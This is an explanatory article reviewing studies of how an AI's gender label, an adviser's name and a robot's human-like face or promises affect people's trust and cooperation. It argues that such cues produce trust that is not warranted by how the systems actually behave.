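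The adviser's name was unrelated to the quality of its advice. Both automated advisers recommended whichever fund the participant had not chosen, so they advised some people to take more risk and others to take less. The experiment can't show whether decisions improved, because neither fund was the right answer and nobody invested real money. Hermann told Dolan that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible.

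### Giving an AI a gender

Gender labels can change what people expect of a partner even when the labels are unrelated to its behaviour. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people in Britain play the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants made their own choices and predicted each partner's. A computer picked every partner's move at random, so all partners were equally reliable.

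| Partner's label | People who expected cooperation | People who cooperated | People who cooperated with an AI with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 73% | 59% | 55% |
| Non-binary | 66% | 50% | 48% |
| No gender | 61% | 49% | 49% |
| Male | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The first two columns of percentages combine human and AI partners, and the expectations are inferred from the choices and motives that Bazazi and colleagues report. Every partner had a 50% chance of cooperating, so people seem to have expected too much cooperation from partners labelled female and too little from those labelled male. Because these were yes-or-no predictions, their distance from 50% doesn't measure exactly how wrong people's beliefs were. But the partners behaved alike, so the labels must have caused the differences in expectations.

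The labels did not improve decisions. Defecting earns more in this game whatever the partner does, so people who cooperated more with partners labelled female gave up points. Some people also expected their partner to cooperate and defected anyway. Among those who defected against an AI, 41% expected it to cooperate, compared with 30% of those who defected against a human. This exploitation was most common with AI partners labelled female.

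In a study by Bazazi and colleagues, people cooperated with AI partners that had no gender 48.5% of the time, almost the same as the 49% for AI partners overall. This doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that giving an AI a gender makes people more cooperative, which they based on finding a smaller gap in cooperation between human and AI partners than earlier studies had.

They also say that people's higher expectations of women are justified, because women tend to cooperate more. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI whose designer picks its gender, since the choice may have nothing to do with how the AI behaves. The icons in the partner selection game also changed only how candidates appeared, but they helped selectors because AI and human candidates behaved differently. A name could help in the same way if a company used it for only one well-tested version of an AI.

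### Promises from a robot

In *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021) tested whether a promise means more when a machine looks human. Each of 162 people in Pisa met a robot with a realistic woman's face, a box with a loudspeaker, or an actress. The participant could take €5 or trust this partner, who then chose between two options. One gave the partner €10 and the participant a five-in-six chance of €12. The other gave the partner €14 and the participant nothing. Trusting the partner therefore paid off on average if the partner was more than 50% likely to choose the first option.

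Before deciding, participants heard either a promise, such as "I will roll the dice", or a message without one, such as "Good luck!" The robot and the box played the same recordings and made their choices with the same program. The program chose according to a simulated mood that depended on how the participant behaved. The promise apparently played no part in its choices.

The robot's human-like face made little difference to trust. Participants trusted the robot 80% of the time and the box 77%. They trusted the actress only 60% of the time, but she had to keep her face still and recite the same lines, so she was not a typical human partner. Promises did not clearly increase trust in any of the three.

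Cominelli and colleagues emphasise that, among people who rated the robot as relatively human-like, all 10 who heard a promise trusted it, compared with 11 of the 13 who heard no promise. The difference is two people, and participants rated the robot only after deciding whether to trust it, so trusting it may have made it seem more human to them.

If promises did make these people trust the robot more, the extra trust was unwarranted, because the robot was no more likely to choose the option that helped them when it had made a promise. The researchers did not report whether promises led to better decisions, but they recommend making robots more human-like because it increases trust. That would help the person deciding whether to trust a robot only if the robot deserved more trust than it was getting.
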